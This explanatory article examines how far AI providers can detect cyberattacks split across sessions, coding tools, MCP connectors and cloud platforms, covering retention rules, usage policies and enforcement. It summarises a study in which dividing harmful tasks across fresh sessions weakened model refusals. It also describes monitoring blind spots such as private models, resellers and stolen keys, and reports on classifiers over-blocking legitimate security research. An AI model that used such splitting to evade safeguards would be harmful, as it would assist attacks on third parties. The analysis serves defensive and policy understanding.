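# Can AI providers detect cyberattacks split across several tools?

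## The parts of an AI-assisted cyber operation

An AI-assisted cyber operation is an attack on computer systems in which the attackers use AI models for part of the work, such as researching the target, writing software or sorting stolen files. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run the best-known models on their own servers, so an attacker who uses one sends each request to a company that forbids attacks and looks for signs of them.

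In a split operation, an attacker divides the steps of a cyberattack among separate sessions, accounts, tools or providers, which can make those signs harder to find. Each company receives only fragments. A fragment is one step of the operation as a provider sees it, and it usually looks harmless on its own. How much any company could notice depends on which fragments it receives, and therefore on how the models, programs and companies connect.

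### Models, tools and the companies that run them

A model provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it. Some customers type into the provider's own chat page. Others use the model API, the interface through which a customer's software sends text to the model and receives its answers. Many API customers build their own products on the model, so a person using one of these products may have an account with the product's maker but not with the provider.

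A session is one conversation or agent run with its own context, the text the model can read while it answers. A new session normally starts with an empty context, even when the same person opens it a minute later. Isak and Dressman (2026) point out in *Magnet*, a paper on misuse across many sessions, that the attacker keeps everything earlier sessions produced, while none of it carries over to the model.

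A model on its own produces only text. It can list the steps for updating a database, but someone has to carry them out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands. Tool calls let software carry out the steps instead. A tool call is a model's structured request to run a named tool with given inputs. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model still runs nothing itself. The customer's program sends the model a request and a list of available tools, and the model returns a tool call. The program runs the tool and sends the conversation back with the result added. The model then makes another tool call or finishes. Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but the customer's software handles the vast majority of tool traffic.

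An agent is a model that works in this loop towards a goal, where each result affects the next call. It may go through many rounds before a person looks at the outcome. The attackers behind GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, used agents for much of their work.

A coding tool is a program, often an editor or a command-line agent, in which a model reads, writes and runs code. The tool and the model can come from different companies. Isak and Dressman used a single coding tool, GitHub Copilot, to access nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for their experiments. A user of such a tool can switch model providers without switching programs or accounts.

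Agents also need connections to outside software, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for making them. It lets a model-driven program call outside tools and receive their results in one common format, so the Model Context Protocol documentation compares it to a USB-C port. A connector, or MCP server, is a program that offers one or more tools in that format, such as tools for searching a database, reading files or querying a web service. Some connectors run on the user's own computer and others on a company's servers over the internet. The release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. This shows how far the standard has spread, though downloads don't measure how many people use it.

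Two features of the protocol matter to a defender. First, the July 2026 version dropped the protocol's session number. Each call now arrives as a self-contained message with the name and version of the calling program, and a connector that needs to link calls has to issue its own marker. Second, the Model Context Protocol architecture leaves permissions and consent to the host, the program in which the user works with the model. This protects users from careless agents but does little against an attacker, who is the user and gives the consent.

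Attackers can also use AI models that no company monitors. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. Requests never leave the machine, so no provider can inspect them.

### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe cyberattacks in stages, and many use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE sorts the behaviour into 15 tactics, each a goal that an attacker may pursue. Older texts list 14 because the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The catalogue has also begun to cover AI. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) adds AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

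Five broader stages take in eleven of the tactics.

| Stage | ATT&CK tactics | Lawful work that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the target | Reconnaissance | Sales research, journalism, the opening of a security test |
| Tools | Resource Development | Ordinary programming, software for security tests |
| Entry | Initial Access, Execution | Authorised tests of a company's defences |
| Movement inside the network | Discovery, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement, Persistence | System administration, authorised tests |
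| Theft | Collection, Exfiltration | Backups, data migration, document review |

Of the remaining four, three run alongside these stages (hiding, disabling defences, and controlling compromised machines remotely) and one aims at damage instead of theft. Attackers skip stages and return to earlier ones, so the order is only a rough guide.

Penetration testers do much of what the middle column describes. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the British government's cyber security centre, defines their job as trying to breach a system's security with "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". According to NIST's *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the American standards agency, an external test often begins with searches of public records about the organisation. In an internal test, the assessor usually starts with an ordinary user's access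 and tries to gain more, up to an administrator's rights.

A penetration tester differs from an attacker in having permission. NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and management documents its approval during planning, before testing starts. Nothing in the testing itself shows that approval. Senior management knows about a covert test, but the organisation's own IT staff do not. Testers can therefore be mistaken for attackers. Rapid7, a security company, recalls that officers arrested employees of Coalfire, a well-respected testing firm, in September 2019 because of confusion over what penetration tests involve. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following February. A model provider has less evidence than the officers had, because it sees only text, and anyone can write that they have permission.

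A dual-use request is one that can help both defenders and attackers. The standard example is finding a flaw in a program, because both the owner who wants to fix it and the attacker who wants to exploit it must know about it. But software that destroys a stranger's data has few legitimate uses, so a request for it is stronger evidence of harmful intent.

MITRE's *Gather Victim Org Information* describes research on the target as hard to prevent because it happens outside the reach of the victim's defences. If the attacker does this research through a model, the provider may hold one of the few early traces of the operation, but that trace also looks the most like legitimate users' work.

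### An operation in six steps

Imagine an operation with six steps, known only by their labels. Two providers, A and B, sell access to different models.

| Step | Label | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research on the target | Provider A's API |
| 2 | Tool-writing | A coding tool that runs Provider B's model |
| 3 | Lookup of the target's systems | A connector, which the coding tool calls |
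| 4 | Entry | A model on the attacker's own machine |
| 5 | Movement inside the network | The same private model |
| 6 | Sorting of the copied files | Provider A's API, in a new session |

Provider A handles steps 1 and 6, perhaps weeks apart. Provider B handles step 2, and its model also writes the tool call for step 3. The vendor of the coding tool and the operator of the connector may each have some record. No AI company handles steps 4 and 5, the most clearly criminal of the six, but those steps can leave traces on the victim's network.

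To connect its two steps, Provider A needs linkage, meaning evidence that separate sessions or accounts belong to the same actor. The provider's records already contain this evidence if the attacker used one account for both steps, but if the attacker used two, it has to come from another source. Even a certain link is only weak evidence of an attack, since an auditor might also research a company and submit many of its files some weeks later.

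### Refusing, recognising and reconstructing

Refusing one harmful request, recognising an operation while it runs, and reconstructing it afterwards are separate abilities, and a provider can have one without the others. Discussions of AI and cyberattacks often treat them as one.

Refusal is a decision about a single request, made when it arrives. The standard is the provider's usage policy, which is the set of contractual rules on what customers may do with its models. The model's training partly enforces this policy, as do misuse classifiers, which are automated systems that score requests, answers or sessions for prohibited use. This works best when the harm is visible in the text. In the six-step operation, steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 might contain nothing that deserves a refusal, and helping could be the right response to each one on its own.

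Isak and Dressman measured how much models' refusals depend on how much of a task they see at once. They took two harmful tasks, one of them a phishing kit, and had an expert divide each into parts. Nine models received the same parts in three ways: all in one message, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a fresh session. They ran each combination of task, model and delivery method 20 times, for 1,080 runs in total, and counted a run as successful if the combined results covered at least half of a checklist of components. The success rate averaged 18.7% for the single message, 26% for the single conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts arrived separately.

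This result calls for some caution because an AI model did the scoring, completing half a checklist counted as success, which is a generous standard, and only one of the two tasks concerned computers. For two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, dividing the task made no meaningful difference. Most of the divided attempts also failed, some because a later session lacked something an earlier one should have supplied. Dividing a task therefore weakens refusal but does not eliminate it, and the effect varies a good deal between models.

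To recognise an operation while it is still running, a provider needs stateful monitoring, which keeps evidence from earlier sessions and uses it to judge new ones, and linkage, which identifies the sessions to judge together. It also needs to be quick. If Provider A recognises the pattern only at step 6, the attacker has already entered the network and copied the files. But after step 1 Provider A has almost no evidence, and a provider that suspends accounts on so little will mostly suspend honest customers.

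Reconstruction begins with a lead, such as a report from the victim, that tells investigators what to search for. Given the victim's name and the date of the breach, Provider A could look for accounts that mentioned the company and might find steps 1 and 6 within hours, even though neither looked odd at the time. Success depends on whether the records still exist and whether other companies will search theirs. Evidence of steps 4 and 5 would have to come from the victim's logs or the attacker's machine. A detailed public account of an operation therefore shows that someone could reconstruct it, but not how early anyone noticed it.

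### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags. Precision is the share of its flags that turn out to be attacks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. In symbols, let TP be the number of attacks flagged, FN the attacks missed, FP the harmless items flagged and TN the harmless items passed:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
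- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

A detector with a low false positive rate can still have poor precision, especially when attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, 100 of which belong to attacks, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 attack sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so precision is about 0.9%, and reviewers must read about 112 flagged sessions for each attack session they find. If the false positive rate fell to 0.01% at the same recall, there would be about 100 false flags and precision would rise to 47%. But recall would usually fall too, because a stricter threshold also misses more attacks.

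Providers can estimate precision by reviewing what they flagged. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the attacks that went unnoticed. Recall figures mostly come from tests in which researchers plant attacks, and are reliable only to the extent that those attacks resemble real ones.

A detector's recall also depends on whether it is counted in fragments or operations. Suppose a detector flags only step 2 of the six-step operation. Its recall in fragments is one in six, or 17%. If an investigator uses that flag to find the other steps, its recall in operations is 100%. If Provider B only closes the session, recall in fragments is still 17%, but the operation continues.

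## What a model provider can see through an API, a coding tool and a connector

A model provider can see the text that enters its model's context, the text the model writes in reply, and some records about the account. It can't see what happens on the user's machine unless a program sends that information to the model. Much of an attack never passes through a model, so the provider sees only part of it even when the attacker uses its services at every step.

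### A direct API call

In the simplest channel, the customer's program sends a request straight to the model API. The request contains the conversation so far, the name of a model and an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the customer's account.

Most model APIs don't carry context from one request to the next, so the customer's program resends the whole conversation at each turn, and the last request of a session usually contains the entire session. Some interfaces store the conversation for the customer instead. OpenAI, for example, keeps the responses from one of its main interfaces for at least 30 days by default.

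The provider also has data about the account. OpenAI distinguishes customer content, such as prompts and answers, from system data, which includes account details, usage statistics and billing information. System data can show who pays for an account and how much it is used, but not what the customer asked.

The provider can't see what happens to an answer after it leaves the provider's servers. The customer might ignore it, run it as a program or paste it into another company's model. Text from another model looks the same in a request as text the customer typed.

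Tools let a provider see more, but how much more depends on where they run. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic's code execution tool runs programs in containers whose data the company keeps for up to 30 days. The tools for running commands, editing text and operating a computer through its screen run in the customer's own environment, so Anthropic learns what they did only through the results that the customer's program sends back.

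### A request from a coding tool

A coding tool sends much more than its user types. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, runs on the user's machine and, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. If a user asks it to fix a bug, for example, the model might call a tool to read a file, and Claude Code would send the file's contents to the model. The model might then write a fix and call another tool to run the tests, and Claude Code would send back the test output. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, lists file contents, command outputs and connector results among the data sent to Anthropic's API. Files that the tool doesn't read stay on the machine.

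This gives the provider a detailed record of how someone wrote a program, but not necessarily of how it was used. If the user later runs the program without Claude Code, Anthropic may have the code but no evidence that it ran, where it ran or what it did. If the model starts the program through a tool call, Anthropic receives the tool's output but no record of anything else the program does.

Claude Code also stores transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default. These could help investigators who later obtain the machine, but Anthropic doesn't receive them automatically.

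Anthropic also collects some operational data from Claude Code, such as response times and usage patterns, but not code or file paths. Most of this collection is off by default when the model runs on another company's cloud. But whichever company runs the model, Claude Code sends Anthropic a site's hostname before fetching a page from it, and Anthropic compares the hostname with a list of unsafe sites. Anthropic can therefore receive the name of a site even when it doesn't receive the conversation. This check offers little evidence of an attack because it leaves out the page's full address and contents, and users can turn it off.

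Anthropic can see much more when the coding tool runs on Anthropic's servers. In Claude Code on the web, each session runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy for audit logging and abuse prevention. Anthropic can therefore log a program's connections even if the model never reads the results.

### An MCP exchange

When a model uses a connector, the user's program stands between them and passes messages in both directions. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification defines the requests for listing and calling tools. A typical exchange has six steps:

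1. The user's program asks the connector for its list of tools. The connector returns their names, descriptions and expected inputs. The provider sees none of this yet.
2. The program adds the list to the model's context and sends it with the user's request. The provider now sees which tools the program has offered the model, including those the model never uses.
3. The model returns a tool call, such as a request to run a search tool with the word "otters". The provider sees the call because its model wrote it.
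4. The program sends the call to the connector. In a sample message from the Model Context Protocol, this contains the name of the tool, the search word, and the calling program's name and version. The message doesn't pass through the provider.
5. The connector does the work and returns a result to the program. The provider can't see how it did the work, which other systems it contacted or which passwords it used.
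6. The program adds the result to the conversation and sends it to the provider, so that the model can continue. The provider now sees the result.

The provider's record of the exchange therefore comes from a program that the user controls. The program might shorten a long result before returning it, often because long contexts cost more. It can also call the connector without involving the model, and the provider would have no record of that call.

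Removing the protocol's session number may make one piece of evidence easier for a provider to see. The number travelled in a header between the program and the connector, where the provider wouldn't normally see it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), connectors can instead issue markers, which travel as ordinary inputs to their tools. The model writes those inputs, so the markers appear in its context. In principle, a provider that found the same marker in two sessions could use it to link them. However, many connectors don't need to link calls and won't issue markers.

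The model provider sees the same things whether a connector runs on the user's machine or on a company's servers, because the user's program makes the calls in both cases. The location matters more to investigators, because a company that operates a remote connector may have its own records, while a local connector may leave none outside the user's machine and the systems it contacts.

Anthropic and OpenAI can also call remote connectors directly. The customer names the connector in the API request, and the provider's servers fetch the tool list, send the calls and receive the results. The provider knows which connector the model used and gets each result before the customer's program can change it. It still can't see what happens inside the connector. OpenAI treats connectors of this kind as third-party services with their own rules on storing data.

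### Intermediaries and API keys

The attacker described so far has an account with the provider. Many people instead reach a model through another company, and the provider may then see their text without knowing who they are.

A coding-tool vendor may send all its users' requests under its own account. The provider then sees one large customer and can't easily tell whether two sessions came from the same person unless the vendor labels the requests. The vendor knows which user sent each request but may not keep the text. Anthropic lets API customers create profiles with metadata about their own end customers. These could give Anthropic some of the missing information, but they are only as accurate as the information the vendor collects.

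Some tools let users supply their own API keys. The provider can then link the requests to the user's account and compare them with requests the account sent from elsewhere. But attackers also steal keys, and the provider's records then identify the victim.

A reseller buys access to models and sells it to its own customers. The provider can identify the reseller from its records, but only the reseller has records that identify the customer. Mesh Intelligence's *Who Reads Your Prompts* compares six routes to AI models, including OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through a single interface. A request can also pass through more than one intermediary, for example from a coding tool to a reseller to a cloud platform, and an investigator may need records from each to identify the user.

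### Models on cloud platforms

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models on their cloud platforms. Sometimes the cloud company runs the model and monitors its use, so the company that developed the model receives little or no data about that use. If one customer uses a Claude model directly through Anthropic and another uses the same model through a cloud platform, Anthropic may therefore see only the first customer's activity.

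Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the monitoring on Amazon Bedrock, its service for AI models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it doesn't share prompts or answers with the models' developers. AWS staff carry out the human review that Anthropic's most capable models require as a condition of access. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, however, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. AWS now describes the setting that allowed this as a legacy option that no longer causes any sharing.

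Anthropic might still have received summary information from AWS. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page allowed AWS to share classifier metrics with model developers, but that permission was missing from the page by November. AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service where Anthropic handles the data itself. Whether an AWS customer's traffic reaches Anthropic therefore depends on which of the two services the customer chose.

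Google Cloud's prompt logging varies by model and customer contract. Google uses prompt logging to monitor its own models, and its employees may review prompts that its classifiers flag. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Google logs every prompt and answer for certain models from other companies that it designates "Advanced AI". These include all versions of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Both Google and the models' developers run automated tools on these logs. For other companies' remaining models, Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default.

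Google and Anthropic give different accounts of what happens to data from Claude Fable 5 on this platform. Google tells customers that they must share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the logs there, but neither company confirms this. Anthropic also offers a version of Claude on Google Cloud that it manages itself, and it handles that version's data.

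On Microsoft's platform, which company handles the data depends on who developed the model. Anthropic handles the data for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft monitors the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud, and according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), OpenAI can't access the stored prompts. Large customers can apply for modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft doesn't store prompts. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

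### How long the records last

A provider can compare two sessions only if it still has the earlier one. The following table shows how long companies usually keep prompts and answers.

| Service | What the company keeps | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, commercial accounts | Prompts and answers | 30 days |
| Anthropic, consumer accounts | Prompts and answers | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training |
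| Bedrock, Claude Fable models | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Bedrock, OpenAI models except its open-weight ones | Traffic that classifiers flag | Up to 30 days |
| Bedrock, earlier Claude models such as Opus 4.8 | Nothing | None |
| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Prompts that Google logs after a classifier flags suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
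| Azure, OpenAI models | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |

It is not entirely clear how long Anthropic keeps commercial customers' data. *Data usage*, its page for Claude Code, lists 30 days as standard, but according to *API and data retention*, the API keeps no conversation content by default, except for the most capable models. When Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for those models, it told organisations without special arrangements that nothing would change for them, which suggests that it already kept their data for 30 days.

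Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI may keep its logs beyond 30 days when the law requires it or when OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

With these retention periods, a provider can review more of an operation if it notices it early. In the six-step operation, Provider A handles the research on the target and the sorting of the copied files. If five weeks pass between these steps and Provider A keeps unflagged text for 30 days, it will have deleted the unflagged research conversation before the files arrive, even if the same account sent both. It will still know that the account was active earlier, and perhaps how a classifier scored the session, but it won't be able to reread the conversation.

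### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after responding. Companies with sensitive data want ZDR for privacy, and they usually need the provider's approval to get it. The model still processes the text, and classifiers can still check it as it arrives, but the provider can't normally compare it with a later session. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers assess each interaction individually.

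Providers can still keep some data under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged content for two years, as it may for other customers. ZDR also doesn't cover some features because they need storage, including Anthropic's code execution tool and its remote connector feature. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for particular models from particular customers if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and review the content that its classifiers flag.

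The approval process limits how much ZDR helps attackers. Someone who opens an ordinary account doesn't get it automatically, so the provider usually keeps their text for a month. Attackers who steal a key from an approved company or gain access through a product with ZDR pose a greater risk. Their requests are mixed in with those of a customer the provider has good reason to trust.

### Exceptions for the most capable models

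In June 2026, Anthropic ended its usual zero data retention (ZDR) option for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires companies to keep prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors for at least 30 days on every platform. Anthropic added versions 5.1 to the list in August and 5.2 in November. Its reason for the requirement is that espionage and data extortion campaigns may become visible only when classifiers examine many requests together. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something.

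Many banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations found this requirement difficult to accept. In September, Anthropic responded with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a plan that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen keys, and send any flags to the customer, whose staff can investigate without a review by Anthropic employees. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR. On Bedrock this exception runs until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

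OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. The system looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but not the content behind it. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more. OpenAI's documentation now lists the system among its data controls, along with a version that keeps encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it.

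Both systems restore some of the history that ZDR removes. They work best against a thief who uses a customer's key, because the customer can recognise activity that its staff didn't carry out. They help less if the suspicious user works for the customer and has some control over the investigation. An operation spread over several customers is even harder to detect, because each customer's text is stored separately and the provider would probably have to compare brief alerts instead of conversations.

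### The six-step operation from the providers' side

The table below assumes that the attacker uses ordinary accounts without ZDR, and that the coding tool calls the connector itself.

| Step | What its provider sees | What its provider doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research on the target | Provider A sees the questions, the answers and the account | Research without the model, and the attacker's use of the answers |
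| 2. Tool-writing | Provider B sees the prompts, the files the model reads, the code it writes and the results of its tool calls | Unread files, later use of the program, and possibly the user's identity if the vendor sends requests under its own account |
| 3. Lookup of the target's systems | Provider B sees the connector's tool list, the model's tool call and the result that the coding tool returns | The connector's internal work, and any calls to it without the model |
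| 4. Entry | No provider is involved | Everything |
| 5. Movement inside the network | No provider is involved | Everything |
| 6. Sorting of the copied files | Provider A sees the text of the files that the attacker submits, and the model's answers | How the attacker got the files, and the text of step 1 if Provider A has deleted it |

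## What usage policies forbid and what enforcing them requires

A provider that can read a request still needs a rule to judge it by. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all forbid attacks on other people's computers. They differ in how detailed they are and in how they treat work that a system's owner has approved.

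### The cyber rules of three providers

Anthropic's document shows no date, so the date below comes from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Effective 12 November 2026 | Effective 20 November 2026 | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
| Main cyber bans | Unauthorised access, unauthorised searches for flaws, malware, denial-of-service attacks | Destruction, compromise or breach of another's system | Phishing, malware, disruption of services |
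| Owner's permission | Explicit exception | No explicit exception | Only general exceptions, such as for science or public benefit |
| Agents | Users answer for what their agents do through tools | No mention | No mention |
| Avoiding detection | Bans on circumventing safeguards and on using several accounts to avoid detection | Ban on circumventing safeguards | Ban on circumventing abuse protections |

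Anthropic lists eight bans under the heading of compromising computers and networks. Six apply only to unauthorised activity. The other two, on malware and on denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unusable, have no such limit. But the list ends with an exception for security research, testing and tool development on systems the user owns or has permission to test. It also exempts work within a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws.

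The scope of this exception is unclear. It seems to cover malware written for an authorised test, but Anthropic's separate section on fraud also bans malware and phishing, with no such exception. Some activities remain banned even if the owner consents. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which describes looser safeguards for verified security professionals, still bars them from denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data.

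OpenAI's usage policy covers cyberattacks in one line. Read literally, that line could forbid penetration testing, since testers breach another company's system. But OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes penetration testing as important defensive work, so the company evidently doesn't read the line that way.

Anthropic's rule extends to actions agents take "through tools, browsers, or connected systems", so a customer is still responsible even if the agent chose the action. OpenAI has separate rules for its consumer agent, ChatGPT agent, and forbids using it for phishing, impersonation and illegal activity. Google's general bans presumably apply to agents as well.

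None of the three policies forbids customers from using several companies' models, which many honest developers do. Anthropic's rule about multiple accounts covers only accounts on its own service.

### One request under three sets of facts

Suppose a user asks a model to scan a company's web server and list any software with known flaws. The same request could come from three different people:

- A penetration tester has a signed contract with the company that names the server and the dates of the test. Anthropic's policy allows the scan.
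- A researcher has no permission but wants to warn the company about any flaws. Anthropic's policy forbids the scan unless the company has invited such work, for example through a vulnerability disclosure policy. OpenAI's rule is harder to apply because a scan is not obviously a breach. Whether the scan is legal may depend on the country.
- An attacker wants a way into the network. All three policies forbid the scan.

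The provider might receive the same words and the same scan results from all three users. They differ in whether they have a contract, what they intend and what they do next, and none of these has to appear in the conversation. Permission can also expire, so if the tester's contract ended on Friday, the same scan on Monday is unauthorised.

Providers can ask for evidence of permission. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams that want looser safeguards to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation helps establish that the team is genuine, but Anthropic can't tell from it whether a particular server is part of a particular test. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* likewise says that approval for a more capable model doesn't set the scope of an engagement. OpenAI advises customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to compare each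 tool call with the approved scope before running it, which leaves the judgement to the customer.

The problem is worse in a split operation. In the six-step operation, the research in step 1 breaks Provider A's policy only because of what the attacker intends to do on a private model in step 4. Provider A can't apply its policy correctly to step 1 without knowing something about the rest of the operation.

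### From the provider to the coding tool and the connector

Anthropic's policy covers everyone who submits inputs to its services, including developers, people who reach Claude through a cloud platform or an authorised reseller, and the end users of products built on Claude. If Provider B were Anthropic, the policy would cover both the coding-tool vendor and the attacker who uses the tool. But Anthropic may not know who the attacker is, and its strongest sanction is against the vendor's account.

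Vendors take on responsibility for their users. OpenAI's business terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. An archived Google Cloud policy (2025) barred customers from letting third parties misuse its services. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) required developers to follow the Prohibited Use Policy and barred them from bypassing the models' safety features.

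A company that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models also needs OpenAI's approval. An application that uses a model to power its own features doesn't, so the rule probably affects resellers more than ordinary coding tools. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, including by services that route requests through consumer subscriptions.

None of the three policies explicitly requires vendors to monitor their users for attacks, but OpenAI gives vendors a strong reason to tell their users apart. A vendor can attach a `safety_identifier`, a label unique to each end user, to its API requests. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may then cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without these labels, the vendor's whole organisation may lose access.

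An honest user who reaches a model through another company's tool may have nobody to ask for looser safeguards. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that most prompts were blocked under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's application form for looser safeguards sent the user back to Cursor. The user was then told on the forum that Cursor was still working on the option and would offer it to enterprise teams first.

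Anthropic's *Usage Policy* doesn't seem to apply to someone who publishes an independent connector but never sends text to Claude, because that person doesn't submit inputs to Anthropic. If Anthropic lists the connector in one of its directories, its *Software Directory Policy* applies. OpenAI's terms for third-party products govern the customer who chooses to use those products. An unlisted connector's author still has to obey the law and the terms of any company that hosts the connector, but may have no agreement with a model provider. Responsibility for the lookup in step 3 then rests with the user whose agent made the call.

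### The steps of enforcement

Providers have several responses to suspected misuse. The more a response costs an innocent user, the more evidence it should need.

| Response | Evidence it needs | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or block | Signs of risk in one request or conversation | Report a mistake |
| Switch to a weaker model | The same, even if the purpose is unclear | Continue with the weaker model or report a mistake |
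| Warning | Signs of a violation that the provider can tie to an account | Appeal |
| Suspension | Activity above a threshold, sometimes with human review | Appeal or wait |
| Ban | A serious violation or repeated ones | Appeal |
| Referral to authorities | Facts that investigators can use, such as an identity or a victim | Respond through the legal process |

Under Anthropic's policy, a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI tells users the same about its safety notices. The distinction is necessary because Anthropic, according to an older version of its help page, blocked not only requests that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, but also high-risk dual-use requests that can be legitimate, such as exploiting a vulnerability.

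Switching models lets a provider limit the help it gives without deciding what the user intends. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, requests for exploits or penetration testing may go to the less capable Opus 4.8, while Opus 5 continues to help users check their own source code. The classifiers that trigger the switch also read files and connector results, so material the user never typed can cause it. API customers have to set up switching themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. OpenAI rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 in early 2026. With GPT-5.6, it began running extra checks and letting users decide whether to retry on a weaker model.

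Warnings and suspensions depend on an account's record. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across the whole account reach set thresholds. OpenAI suspends API access when suspicious cyber activity passes its thresholds, and customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends can contact support. Google may first email a Gemini API developer to understand the project, then limit or suspend access. For serious violations, it may also close the developer's access to other Google services.

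The providers also describe different standards of proof. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation. Google says it notifies users once it has confirmed a violation and restricts accounts after repeated ones. Acting on suspicion stops attackers sooner but makes the appeals process more important.

All three companies accept appeals. Users banned by Anthropic must log in to reach the appeal form, while OpenAI and Google put a link in the notice. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number appealed.

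These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how often Anthropic wrongly accuses security researchers. They also don't give an overall error rate, because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal and some innocent users may not have appealed.

A banned user can also return through another account. Anthropic forbids this, but to enforce the rule it has to link the new account to the old one.

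Anthropic and OpenAI commit to reporting child sexual abuse material, but none of the three policies commits a company to reporting a cyberattack to the police or the victim. The companies can still choose to report one.

### The complaint from security researchers

Security researchers complain that enforcement interrupts legitimate work. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked when he asked Claude Code about new configuration options in git, a tool for tracking changes to code. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that if earlier parts of a conversation had triggered the safeguards, even a simple follow-up message could fail, and the researcher had to start again.

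Users who appeal a warning may not learn what caused it. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes a warning that arrived about a day after he finished work on his company's own systems. The reply to his appeal didn't identify the prompt that caused the warning. This is one user's account, and OpenAI may have had reasons he didn't know about. Detailed explanations would help honest users correct mistakes, but they would also help attackers learn what the monitors flag.

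Both companies admit that they block some legitimate work, and both offer verified access for security professionals. Anthropic says it is adjusting its classifiers to reduce false positives and considering signs that an account is trustworthy. OpenAI says it is still calibrating its systems and expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. But security researchers probably produce a small portion of traffic, so the systems could block much of their work and still fit that description.

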